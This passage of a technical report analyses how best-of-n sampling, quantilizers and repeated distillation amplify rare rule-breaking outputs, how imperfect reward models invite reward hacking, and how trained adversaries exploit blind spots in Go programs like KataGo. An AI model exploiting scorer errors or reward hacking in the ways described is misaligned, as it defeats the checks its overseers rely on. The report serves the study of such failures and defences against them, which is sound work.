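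When the rate of rule-breaking answers varies across tasks, the average rate overstates how many tasks will be affected as n grows and understates the risk on those tasks. Suppose the average is 1/10,000. If every task has that rate, best-of-10,000 will draw at least one rule-breaking answer on 63% of tasks. If instead one task in a hundred has a rate of 1% and the others have a rate of zero, no more than 1% of tasks can ever be affected, but on those tasks a violation is 63% likely after only 100 draws and practically certain after 1,000.

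Schaeffer and colleagues also offer a partial remedy for rates too small to measure. With 1,000 samples per problem, a problem with no successes could have a rate anywhere from zero to roughly one in a thousand. Their method fits a curve to the whole distribution of rates, using the number of problems with no successes, and then projects success at larger k. On artificial data where b was known, its error in b was about a tenth of the standard method's. A tester could apply the same idea to rule-breaking, but the projection would depend on the shape of the fitted curve where there is the least data.

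Coverage still overstates what a system returns when its scorer can't distinguish the rare answer from the others. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Selecting answers by majority vote or reward model did far worse, and the largest improvement among these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting works against rare answers because it returns the most common one. By the same reasoning, a rule-breaking proposal in a large pool may do no harm if the scorer doesn't give it an unusually high score.

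### Why a small KL divergence can hide a large change

Researchers often summarise how far selection has moved a model's output with the KL divergence, the measure behind the penalty in AlphaZero's search. Here it runs in the opposite direction: it averages, over the answers that selection returns, the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each answer's probability. The usual figure for best-of-n is

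log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. This gives 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general an upper bound on the divergence. It is exact in the idealised case where answers are continuous, no two draws coincide and no scores tie. It is nearly exact when n times the probability of the chosen answer is small, as with long free-form text. For a question with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) restates the bound and derives a looser one, log n, as a special case of a result on softened selection.

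Neither the bound on the divergence nor its true value shows much about how often best-of-n returns a rare answer. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with five possible answers, in which the best has a probability of 1/10,000 and the other four are equally likely. With a few dozen draws, best-of-n returns the second-best answer almost every time, and the divergence is about 1.39. With 100 draws, best-of-n is about a hundred times as likely as a single draw to return the best answer, but the divergence is still only about 1.41. This is because the divergence is an average that weights each answer by how often best-of-n returns it, and the best answer is still returned only 1% of the time.

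Raising an event's probability from 0.01% to 1% can require a KL divergence of as little as 0.036. The formula gives a divergence of 0.19 for best-of-2, which can raise the same event's probability to at most 0.02%. But a model that reached a divergence of 0.19 through another method, such as reinforcement learning, could produce the event almost 4% of the time. Two models with equal divergence from the same starting point can therefore differ in how often they break a rule by a factor of nearly 200.

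Beirami and colleagues suggest that a bound on the divergence could help risk teams ensure that a deployed model does not drift too far from a safe one. That is reasonable for common behaviour, but for a rare and serious violation, the guarantee that matters is a limit on how many times more likely the violation can become, which best-of-n provides. In a related result, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when scoring errors have heavy tails, a model can earn very high reward with no real benefit despite a KL penalty.

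Softened selection gives a tighter cap. In the version that Aminian and colleagues study, the system picks one of the n candidates at random, with weights e^(βr) for a score r between 0 and 1. The divergence is at most the logarithm of n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β)), and amplification is at most the expression inside the logarithm. With β = 2, that expression stays below 7.4 for any n, so a proposal with a base rate of 1/10,000 is returned less than 0.08% of the time, even from a pool of 10,000. The drawback is that the same limit applies to a rare and excellent honest answer.

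### Quantilizers: choosing the ceiling in advance

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made such a cap a design principle in a proposal summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). An agent that maximises an imperfect measure of success may find a strategy that scores well but does great damage. A *quantilizer* instead takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

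Quantilizing limits expected harm because restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, whatever the harm is and whether or not anyone has thought to measure it. The limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Taylor also shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way, because an agent whose probabilities are capped does best by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

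Best-of-n has the same kind of ceiling, with n in place of 1/q, but a quantilizer's ceiling doesn't depend on the number of samples. Suppose that a system draws 10,000 answers, that 1 in 10,000 answers breaks a rule on average, and that the scorer ranks those answers highest. If the system returns the top answer, it breaks the rule 63% of the time. If it picks at random from the top 100, it breaks the rule 1% of the time. The rate is still 1% if it draws a million answers and picks at random from the top 10,000, because the larger pool only makes the estimate of the top 1% more accurate.

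How useful this is depends first on the trusted distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on building quantilizers by sampling from a language model, points out that the distribution must be safe enough to sample many times without a disastrous result. A model that imitates people may occasionally imitate a malicious person, or a deceptive AI posing as a helpful one. The post argues that lowering q reduces safety as much as it increases capability, because it makes both brilliant and dangerous answers more likely. It also describes the method as computationally demanding, because the computation required grows as 1/q while the optimisation gained grows only as the logarithm of 1/q.

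A reply under the post rejects the comparison with the original model, arguing that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than an unrestricted maximiser, provided that the starting distribution is safe and the task doesn't need very strong filtering. That defence is sound, but it depends mostly on those two conditions. On a task where honest success has a probability of 1/10,000, a cap of 100 allows success at most 1% of the time. Another comment points out that the guarantee needs a limit on how bad an action can be. A hundredfold increase in the chance of a small loss may be acceptable, but even a small multiple of the original risk may be too much if the loss would be catastrophic.

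MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The cap applies to each decision, so the caps multiply over a sequence. Ten successive choices at q = 0.1 could make one particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Protection is therefore much weaker against a harm that needs all ten steps than against a harm that needs one.

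### Training on the selected outputs

The same multiplication occurs when developers train a proposer on the outputs that selection returned. *Expert iteration* is the general name for alternating search with imitation. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) applied the method to the board game Hex. A tree search acts as the expert, and a neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate it. The improved network then guides the next search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) places AlphaZero in the same family, although AlphaZero's individual rounds have no n-fold limit.

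For language models, the equivalent is best-of-n distillation. Running best-of-n on every request takes a lot of compute, so Sessa and colleagues fine-tune a model to produce in one sample what best-of-n would return. They then repeat this from the improved model. Applying best-of-n to a best-of-n distribution is equivalent to best-of-n² from the original model, and k rounds are equivalent to best-of-nᵏ.

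For a rare proposal that the scorer always prefers, one round reduces the share of other answers from 1 − p to (1 − p)ⁿ. The next round raises that share to the power n again. After k rounds, a single sample from the model is the rare proposal with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(nᵏ)

With p at one in a million and n = 16, five rounds are enough to make it the most likely outcome.

| Rounds of training | Equivalent draws from the original model | Chance in a single sample |
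|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.026% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 65% |

No single round looks extreme. Each prompt needs 80 draws in total, compared with about a million for the same effect without training. The rise is also hard to notice early. A tester who took 1,000 samples after the second round, three rounds before violations became the norm, would have a 77% chance of seeing none. Sessa and colleagues favour n = 2 for stability. This slows the growth to a doubling per round, but the violation rate still rises a million-fold after twenty rounds.

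The calculation assumes that the scorer always prefers the proposal and that training copies the selected distribution exactly. Real training can violate the second assumption, making the rate lower or higher than calculated. If developers train on 50,000 selected answers in the first round, the expected number of rule-breaking examples among them is 0.8, and there is a 45% chance of none. The model would then have nothing to imitate, and the proposal might disappear. A few examples could also teach a general habit and raise the rate more than n-fold. The error would barely affect the training objective. When the true rate is 0.0016%, underestimating it tenfold adds only about 0.00002 to the divergence of the selected distribution from the model's own. The rounds may also be less distinct than the table implies. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes a version of distillation in which the reference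 model changes gradually, as a running average.

If the scorer penalises the proposal but misses some cases, always missing the same variants is much more dangerous under repeated training than missing an equal share at random. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and never recognises the variants that make up the other 10%. Each round copies those variants, and the rate reaches about 10% after five rounds and 81% after the sixth, so the check delays the problem by less than one round. If each violation instead has an independent 10% chance of being missed each time, the rate initially grows by 16 × 0.1, or 1.6-fold, per round and reaches only about one in 100,000 after five rounds. If the scorer caught 99% at random, violations would become rarer with each round.

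The preference needn't be absolute either. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse image generators that learn from pictures people have picked out of K alternatives. The person chooses at random with weights eʳ, where r is how much they like a picture, so better pictures win more often but not always. One round still multiplies an outcome's probability by at most K. When K is large, the multiplier is eʳ divided by its average over all pictures. An advantage of 0.5 in r then makes a rare outcome about 1.65 times more likely each round, which compounds to a factor of 22,000 over twenty rounds. If the model copies the distribution of chosen pictures exactly and gets no fresh data, it converges on the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start.

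Their experiments followed this pattern for outcomes that were already common. They generated 50,000 small images per round from a model trained on ten classes, kept 2,500 and retrained. When the score was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This score did not target any particular class, but the class proportions still drifted apart because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A scorer that seems neutral toward a violation may likewise score it slightly higher because of some correlated feature, and repeated training would then amplify that difference. The experiments did not test an outcome as rare as one in a million, where losing examples by chance would matter most.

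Mixing in original data can stop the compounding. Ferbach and colleagues train on original and selected data in the ratio 1 to λ, and prove that if λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). The recursion behind their bound also limits the growth in any outcome's probability to a factor of 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)). For K = 16 and λ = 1/30, or about 3% selected data, no outcome can more than double in probability, however many rounds follow. An even mixture contains far too little original data to achieve this. It reduces early growth only from sixteenfold to eightfold per round, and a proposal that the scorer always prefers would still climb to about half of all outputs.

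## Theory of scoring errors: when more samples make the choice worse

The best-of-n calculations assumed a scorer that treats each kind of answer consistently. Real scores contain errors that vary from one answer to the next, and picking the highest score favours answers whose scores are far too high. Drawing more samples produces more of these answers as well as more good ones.

### The winner's curse

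When several companies bid for an oil field that is worth about the same to all of them, the one that most overestimates the oil tends to win and overpay. This *winner's curse* gets worse with more bidders. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people pick the option with the highest estimate, it is worth less on average than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With 100 options it would average 2.5, and with 10,000 about 3.9.

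The curse inflates the winning score, but it doesn't by itself make the choice worse. Suppose the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The top score among 100 answers is then about 3.5 above average, half from true quality and half from error. Among 10,000 answers it is about 5.4, split the same way. The winner's true quality has risen from about 1.8 to 2.7, and the overestimate has grown by the same amount.

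Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the correction shrinks every score by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same, so best-of-n returns the same answer. The correction changes the choice only when the scorer is less reliable for some answers than for others.

*Goodhart's law* describes a worse outcome: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For reward models the usual term is *overoptimisation*, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2023 for cases where raising the score lowers performance on the real objective. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps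 between measure and goal occur (the tail of the gap's distribution).

### Correct and wrong answers compete for the top score

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse tasks where every answer is either correct or wrong. If a single answer is correct with probability p, n draws give about np correct answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

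Drawing a second sample can change whether the chosen answer is correct only if one of the two answers is correct and the other is wrong. The second sample therefore helps if the scorer ranks a correct answer above a wrong one more than half the time. For large n, typical pairs matter much less than whether correct or wrong answers get the very highest scores. A scorer can meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither, which gives four patterns.

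| Accuracy as n grows | Group that usually wins a single comparison | Group with the highest extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | Correct | Correct |
| Falls, then recovers | Wrong | Correct |
| Rises, then falls | Correct | Wrong |
| Falls steadily | Wrong | Wrong |

If scores are normally distributed, an answer from the group with the higher mean usually has the higher score in a single comparison. With enough samples, though, the top score comes from the group with the larger standard deviation. The highest of n scores lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so the advantage of a larger standard deviation grows with n, while the difference between the means stays fixed. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger standard deviation, accuracy rises and then falls towards zero as n grows. Yano and colleagues call this pattern "reward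 hacking".

To estimate where the turn comes, they set the two expected maxima equal, which gives

n* = exp((difference in means)² / 2(difference in spreads)²)

With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 7 for a spread gap of 0.5 and about 259 for 0.3. The table shows the resulting accuracy if half of all answers are correct and the scores of correct answers have a spread of 1.

| Draws | Accuracy, spread gap 0.5 (n* ≈ 7) | Accuracy, spread gap 0.3 (n* ≈ 259) |
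|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 64% | 70% |
| 100 | 45% | 68% |
| 259 | 35% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 42% |

With the gap of 0.5, accuracy peaks near five draws, close to n*. With the gap of 0.3, it peaks at about 71% near fifteen draws and has already fallen seven percentage points by 259 draws. Yano and colleagues say that n* marks the scale at which wrong answers catch up, not the exact optimum. The two agreed well in their simulations, but this example suggests that accuracy can start to fall before the number of draws reaches n*.

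Even in the favourable patterns, an imperfect scorer makes the failure rate fall more slowly as n grows. The rate falls exponentially with a perfect scorer, roughly as e^(−np), but only about as fast as an inverse power of n with Gaussian scores.

### The test on real reward models

Yano and colleagues reused the pools of 10,000 answers per problem from Brown and colleagues' study of repeated sampling. The pools covered 2,878 pairs of problem and language model in mathematics and programming. Yano's team scored every answer with six highly ranked reward models and simulated best-of-n a thousand times at each n.

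On about 71% of problems, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong ones the larger variance, which is the condition for a rise and then a fall. The number of samples at which the fall would begin, n*, differed enormously. On school mathematics problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reward model RAMO gave correct answers a mean of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, against −4 and 1.4 for wrong ones, which puts n* at about 22. For another reward model, scoring Pythia-12B's answers to competition mathematics, the variances were so close (42 and 48) and the means so far apart that n* exceeds 10⁴⁰.

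Variance is also an imperfect guide to the highest scores, because very low scores raise it too but are never selected. In the RAMO example, the upper tail of the wrong answers' scores was only three quarters as long as the lower one. For the four reward models in the Skywork family, wrong answers' scores passed a goodness-of-fit test for a normal distribution only 9% to 45% of the time. The formula for n* assumes a normal distribution, although the comparison between top scores does not.

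The *early-stopping rule* built on this formula needs no correctness labels. As scores arrive, it fits two overlapping normal curves to them and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the curve with the lower mean is wider, the rule computes n* and stops once the number of draws has passed it. The approximation is unreliable for small samples, so the rule always takes at least 32 draws, which is too late if accuracy starts to fall after seven. The table gives accuracy at a planned budget of 8,192 draws.

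| Reward model | All problems: no stopping | All problems: early stopping | Hacking cases: no stopping | Hacking cases: early stopping | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

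Across all problems, plain best-of-n kept improving up to the full budget with each of these reward models, because gains on some problems outweighed losses on others. Those losses were severe. Accuracy on the hacking cases was between 16% and 25% with 32 draws, and the stopping rule recovered only 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost with further draws. Its clearest benefit was saving between a fifth and a third of the draws with almost no loss in overall accuracy. At the same average of 1,024 draws, it also reached 33.9% accuracy, while the variants of a competing stopping rule that could use that budget reached at most 32.2%.

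The rule can fail if wrong answers have the higher mean, because it then mistakes them for the correct ones. It would also stop too early when accuracy falls and later recovers, but only 1.4% of problems met the conditions for that.

### Heavy tails, and errors that depend on quality

Gaussian errors have light tails, so very large ones are extremely rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is huge, usually one of them is huge and the other is of ordinary size.

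Kwa and colleagues apply this to a score U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error. Besides their results on KL penalties, they study accepting only answers that score above a threshold t, which resembles best-of-n with a growing n. If X has a heavy tail and V a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of accepted answers returns to that of unselected answers as t rises. In that case, almost every answer above a very high threshold gets there because of a large error, which is unrelated to its quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers instead grows without bound.

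Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the other scored random sequences and 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. When they searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, they found only modest rewards. This evidence covers only one small and one medium-sized model and a tiny fraction of possible texts. The researchers also warn that later reward sources could be heavier-tailed.

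Even light-tailed errors can be unsafe, because real errors are seldom independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for answers more than 1 from the average, and adds an unbiased error with a standard deviation of 2 to the middling ones. A score above 5 is then more than 10,000 times as likely to come from a middling answer as from an excellent one. However high the threshold, the average quality of answers above it stays below 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as 0, but the calculation gives 1.) They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation with reward models whose tails look light.

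The Gaussian contest between correct and wrong answers is an example of this, since its errors are light-tailed but larger for wrong answers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that when the error and the goal can be correlated, a lighter-tailed error can make the goal's value fall faster.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) recommend best-of-n for light tails and more cautious selection for heavy ones, but they define these terms differently. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to 1. Yano and colleagues object that the shape of the overall distribution isn't enough to decide which method to use, because a heavy upper tail does no harm if the answers in it are correct.

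### Assumptions under which best-of-n does well

Huang and colleagues argued in 2025 that best-of-n is statistically suboptimal and that a regularised method does better. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by changing how both the method and the reward model are judged. They judge a method by its win rate over a single ordinary sample, with true quality deciding each comparison, whereas Huang and colleagues use its expected true reward. They also replace the reward model's squared error with an error measure, ε, that is roughly how often the model misorders two ordinary samples.

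They argue that these measures are closer to practice, because developers usually train reward models on comparisons and have no true numerical reward to check against. Doubling every score also changes the squared error without changing which answer best-of-n picks.

Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its shortfall against a better model has two parts. One shrinks as n grows, because the pool is more likely to contain answers as good as that model's. The other can grow roughly as n·ε, because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely. A reward model that misorders one pair in a thousand could therefore add about ten percentage points to the shortfall at n = 100, ignoring constants and the logarithm. So Sriraman and Block agree with the critics that a large n encourages reward hacking.

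The remedy is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M, applied to the model's own samples. Extra draws no longer weaken its guarantee, but someone still has to choose M.

The dispute is largely about how to count rare disasters. The examples behind the earlier negative result involve a few improbable answers with extreme true rewards, and Sriraman and Block note that such answers barely affect the win rate. A system that wins 99 comparisons in 100 and does something catastrophic in the other has a win rate of 99%. Win rate seems a reasonable measure of everyday helpfulness, but it ignores how severe the failures are, which is most of what matters for a safety restriction, so the optimality result offers little reassurance there.

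### From wrong answers to broken rules

Yano and colleagues studied correct and wrong answers, so applying their analysis to answers that obey or violate a restriction is an inference. If it holds, the choice at large n depends on whether violating candidates reach the very highest scores, which their average score can predict poorly.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 breaks a rule. Permitted answers score 0 on average, with a spread of 1. The scorer marks violations down by 1 on average, but inconsistently, so their scores have a spread of 1.5. Picking the highest-scoring answer at first lowers the violation rate, from 0.10% with one draw to 0.06% with ten. The rate then climbs to 0.12% with 100 draws, 0.29% with 1,000 and 0.74% with 10,000. A developer who tested only small pools would conclude that the scorer was suppressing violations.

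A scorer can order almost all random pairs of answers correctly and still make the choice worse as samples are added. If one answer in 10,000 breaks a rule, only about 0.02% of random pairs contain exactly one violation. A scorer could rank every violation first instead of last and still order 99.98% of pairs correctly. With that scorer, best-of-10,000 would return a violation 63% of the time.

The inference is weakest on the spread of scores. Reward models' scores for wrong mathematical answers may vary widely for reasons that don't apply to violations, and a scorer that reliably recognises a forbidden action would give it consistently low scores. The analysis also leaves out cases where the scorer makes no error, as when a forbidden library really does make a program better.

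## Evidence from Go programs

Go is a good test of these ideas because its rules determine exactly who has won, and researchers can run the same network with or without search. Comparing the results shows how much search adds to the proposal network.

### The same network with and without search

Without search, a Go program plays the move its network rates most probable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites a rating of 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network without search. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that the program reached 5,185 with search after 40 days of training.

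Both ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. A 200-point gap means about three wins in four. AlphaGo Zero with search was rated 2,130 points above its network alone, so the network alone should win about one game in 210,000. That figure is an extrapolation, since no practical match would be long enough to test it.

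AlphaGo Zero's network was a strong player even without search. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0, had a rating of 3,144, and by the rating formula the network would win about 37% of games against it. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) explains that some of this strength came from search, because the network had learned to predict the choices search made.

Wang and colleagues made similar estimates for KataGo, a leading open-source program trained in much the same way.

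| Program | Search per move | Rating gain over the network alone | Expected wins for the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 8 visits | 325 | 13% |
| KataGo | 512 visits | 1,762 | 1 in 25,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Full search | 2,130 | 1 in 210,000 |

In a direct match, KataGo's strongest network at the time, playing without search, won only 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo network searching with 1,600 visits per move.

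These ratings don't measure how improbable the selected moves were. A program might gain hundreds of points just by often playing its network's second- or third-ranked move instead of the first.

### Move 37

The best-known improbable move is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, then one of the world's top professionals, on 10 March 2016. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that several of AlphaGo's moves in that game surprised the expert commentators. Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) says the commentators almost unanimously agreed that no human would play move 37. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

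DeepMind gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". This was the chance of a human playing it, according to the team's statement after the match, quoted on the website History of Information, though DeepMind's wording sounds like AlphaGo's own chance. Fan Hui describes the number the same way as the team on Google Arts & Culture. Dean traces it to the policy network that had learned to imitate human moves.

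The same network suggested moves to AlphaGo's search, so the number is also a measure of how rarely it would have suggested this one. With about 325 empty points, a player choosing at random would have picked it roughly thirty times as often. AlphaGo used the imitating network because its suggestions were more varied than those of the version improved by self-play, but it was not a strong player by itself. It won 11% of games against Pachi, an older open-source program, while the self-play version won 85%.

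As in the worked example for AlphaZero, a prior this low would have delayed the search's first visits to the move without ruling them out. After that, whether the search favored the move depended on its estimated value. AlphaGo's value network had learned from 30 million games that the self-play policy played against itself. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the program must have learned the move's value from self-play, and that another training run might never have explored such moves. AlphaGo could give a high value to a move that its proposer almost never suggested because the two networks had learned from different games.

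### Move 78

In game four, AlphaGo's search underrated Lee's move 78, which DeepMind gives a 1-in-10,000 chance of being played. The move helped Lee to his only win of the match. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, the move was outside AlphaGo's calculations, and the program then made a series of elementary mistakes before resigning.

AlphaGo used the imitating network to suggest its opponent's replies as well as its own moves. Lee's reply probably received few visits or none, which would have left the values of the positions leading to it too high. The reply was also one step deeper in the tree than AlphaGo's own options, so fewer simulations were available to find it. A low prior can therefore make the search miss a flaw in a favoured move as well as the merit of a neglected one. A planning system could similarly overrate a plan that fails only after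 an event its proposer rates as very unlikely.

Both players found one-in-ten-thousand moves within three games, which is less of a coincidence than it sounds. If 200 legal moves each had that probability, a human would play one of them on 2% of turns. The real figure is probably lower, because many legal moves are pointless and much less likely than that. The same arithmetic applies to proposals that defeat a restriction. Each specific way of breaking a rule may be extremely rare even when rule-breaking as a whole is not.

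### Programs trained to beat KataGo

The error at move 78 happened in only one game. Wang and colleagues tested whether an opponent could cause such errors reliably by training programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. In ordinary play, KataGo is far stronger than any person. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*), but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour (羊城晚报).

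An adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights, and it could make only legal moves.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo used. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its final move, but KataGo won only three. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, and by 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

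A second adversary, trained with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, was much harder for KataGo to beat. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Amateurs can see the danger and beat this adversary easily. KataGo lost every game to it without search, 97% of games with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% with 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

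Search probably dealt with the first attack so easily because it needed to look only a couple of moves ahead. After two passes the rules determine the result, so the network's mistaken estimate no longer matters. In the ring attack, the capture may be many moves away, and the value network misjudges the positions in between. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Because the network makes the same error across these positions, averaging its estimates during search doesn't remove it.

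A Go expert on the team examined ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with 256 visits or fewer. In each game, the expert found the last position where KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits. It chose a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. The researchers then took five positions from games that the final adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

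The final adversary had trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves when the earlier adversary beat KataGo at 1,600 visits. Training against a deeper search had apparently taught the final adversary to set traps that KataGo had to see further ahead to avoid.

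The fall in the adversary's win rates may overstate how much search improved KataGo's judgement. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, and these predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. An earlier adversary won all its test games when it simulated KataGo's search in full, but doing this against a large search takes too much computation. The ten positions are better evidence that search helps, because those results did not depend on an adversary's predictions.

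In these tests, more search generally made KataGo harder to beat, unlike the best-of-n cases where drawing more answers lowers accuracy. The adversary found the scorer's errors by training for about a million games, whereas in best-of-n sampling the system's own selection finds them. KataGo's network had trained on about 57 million games without learning to handle these positions, presumably because they hardly ever arise when KataGo plays itself. An error can therefore go unnoticed through millions of ordinary games even if an opponent looking for it can trigger it almost every time.

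Human players can also exploit the weakness, and it isn't limited to KataGo. The team's Go expert learned the ring attack from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack on a copy of AlphaZero. That attack won 90% of games when the program didn't search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

### Attempts at a defence

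KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the ring attack. The program soon became nearly immune to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also tried a stronger defence, alternating nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo.

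| KataGo version | Ring-attack adversary | Adversary's win rate with less search by KataGo | With more search by KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Retrained | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 |
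| Nine rounds of attack and defence | From the final round | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |

The last two rows describe the same defended network, yet more search nearly eliminated one attack and only weakened the other. A test against a single known attack can therefore be misleading about how much protection search provides. The nine rounds also seem to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the defended one at equal search.

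The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program played at about the level of the best humans, but a retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design didn't cause the vulnerability. They suspect self-play training, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots.

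Each defence worked well against the attacks used to train it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. In their experiments, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

### What games cannot show

Move 37 was unconventional but legal. Programs like AlphaZero search only legal moves, so game records can't show how often a search would select a forbidden candidate if the proposer could generate one. The final score also fully measures what the designers wanted, which was to win under the rules. KataGo's failures were errors in estimating that score, so they are not evidence about how a search handles restrictions.

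A ban on passing was the closest these experiments came to an added restriction. To stop the first adversary, Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing while it had any legal move outside territory that was already completely safe. The program could check this condition exactly before every move, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. But the ban did not prevent the ring attack, which the researchers discovered by training a new adversary against the restricted program.

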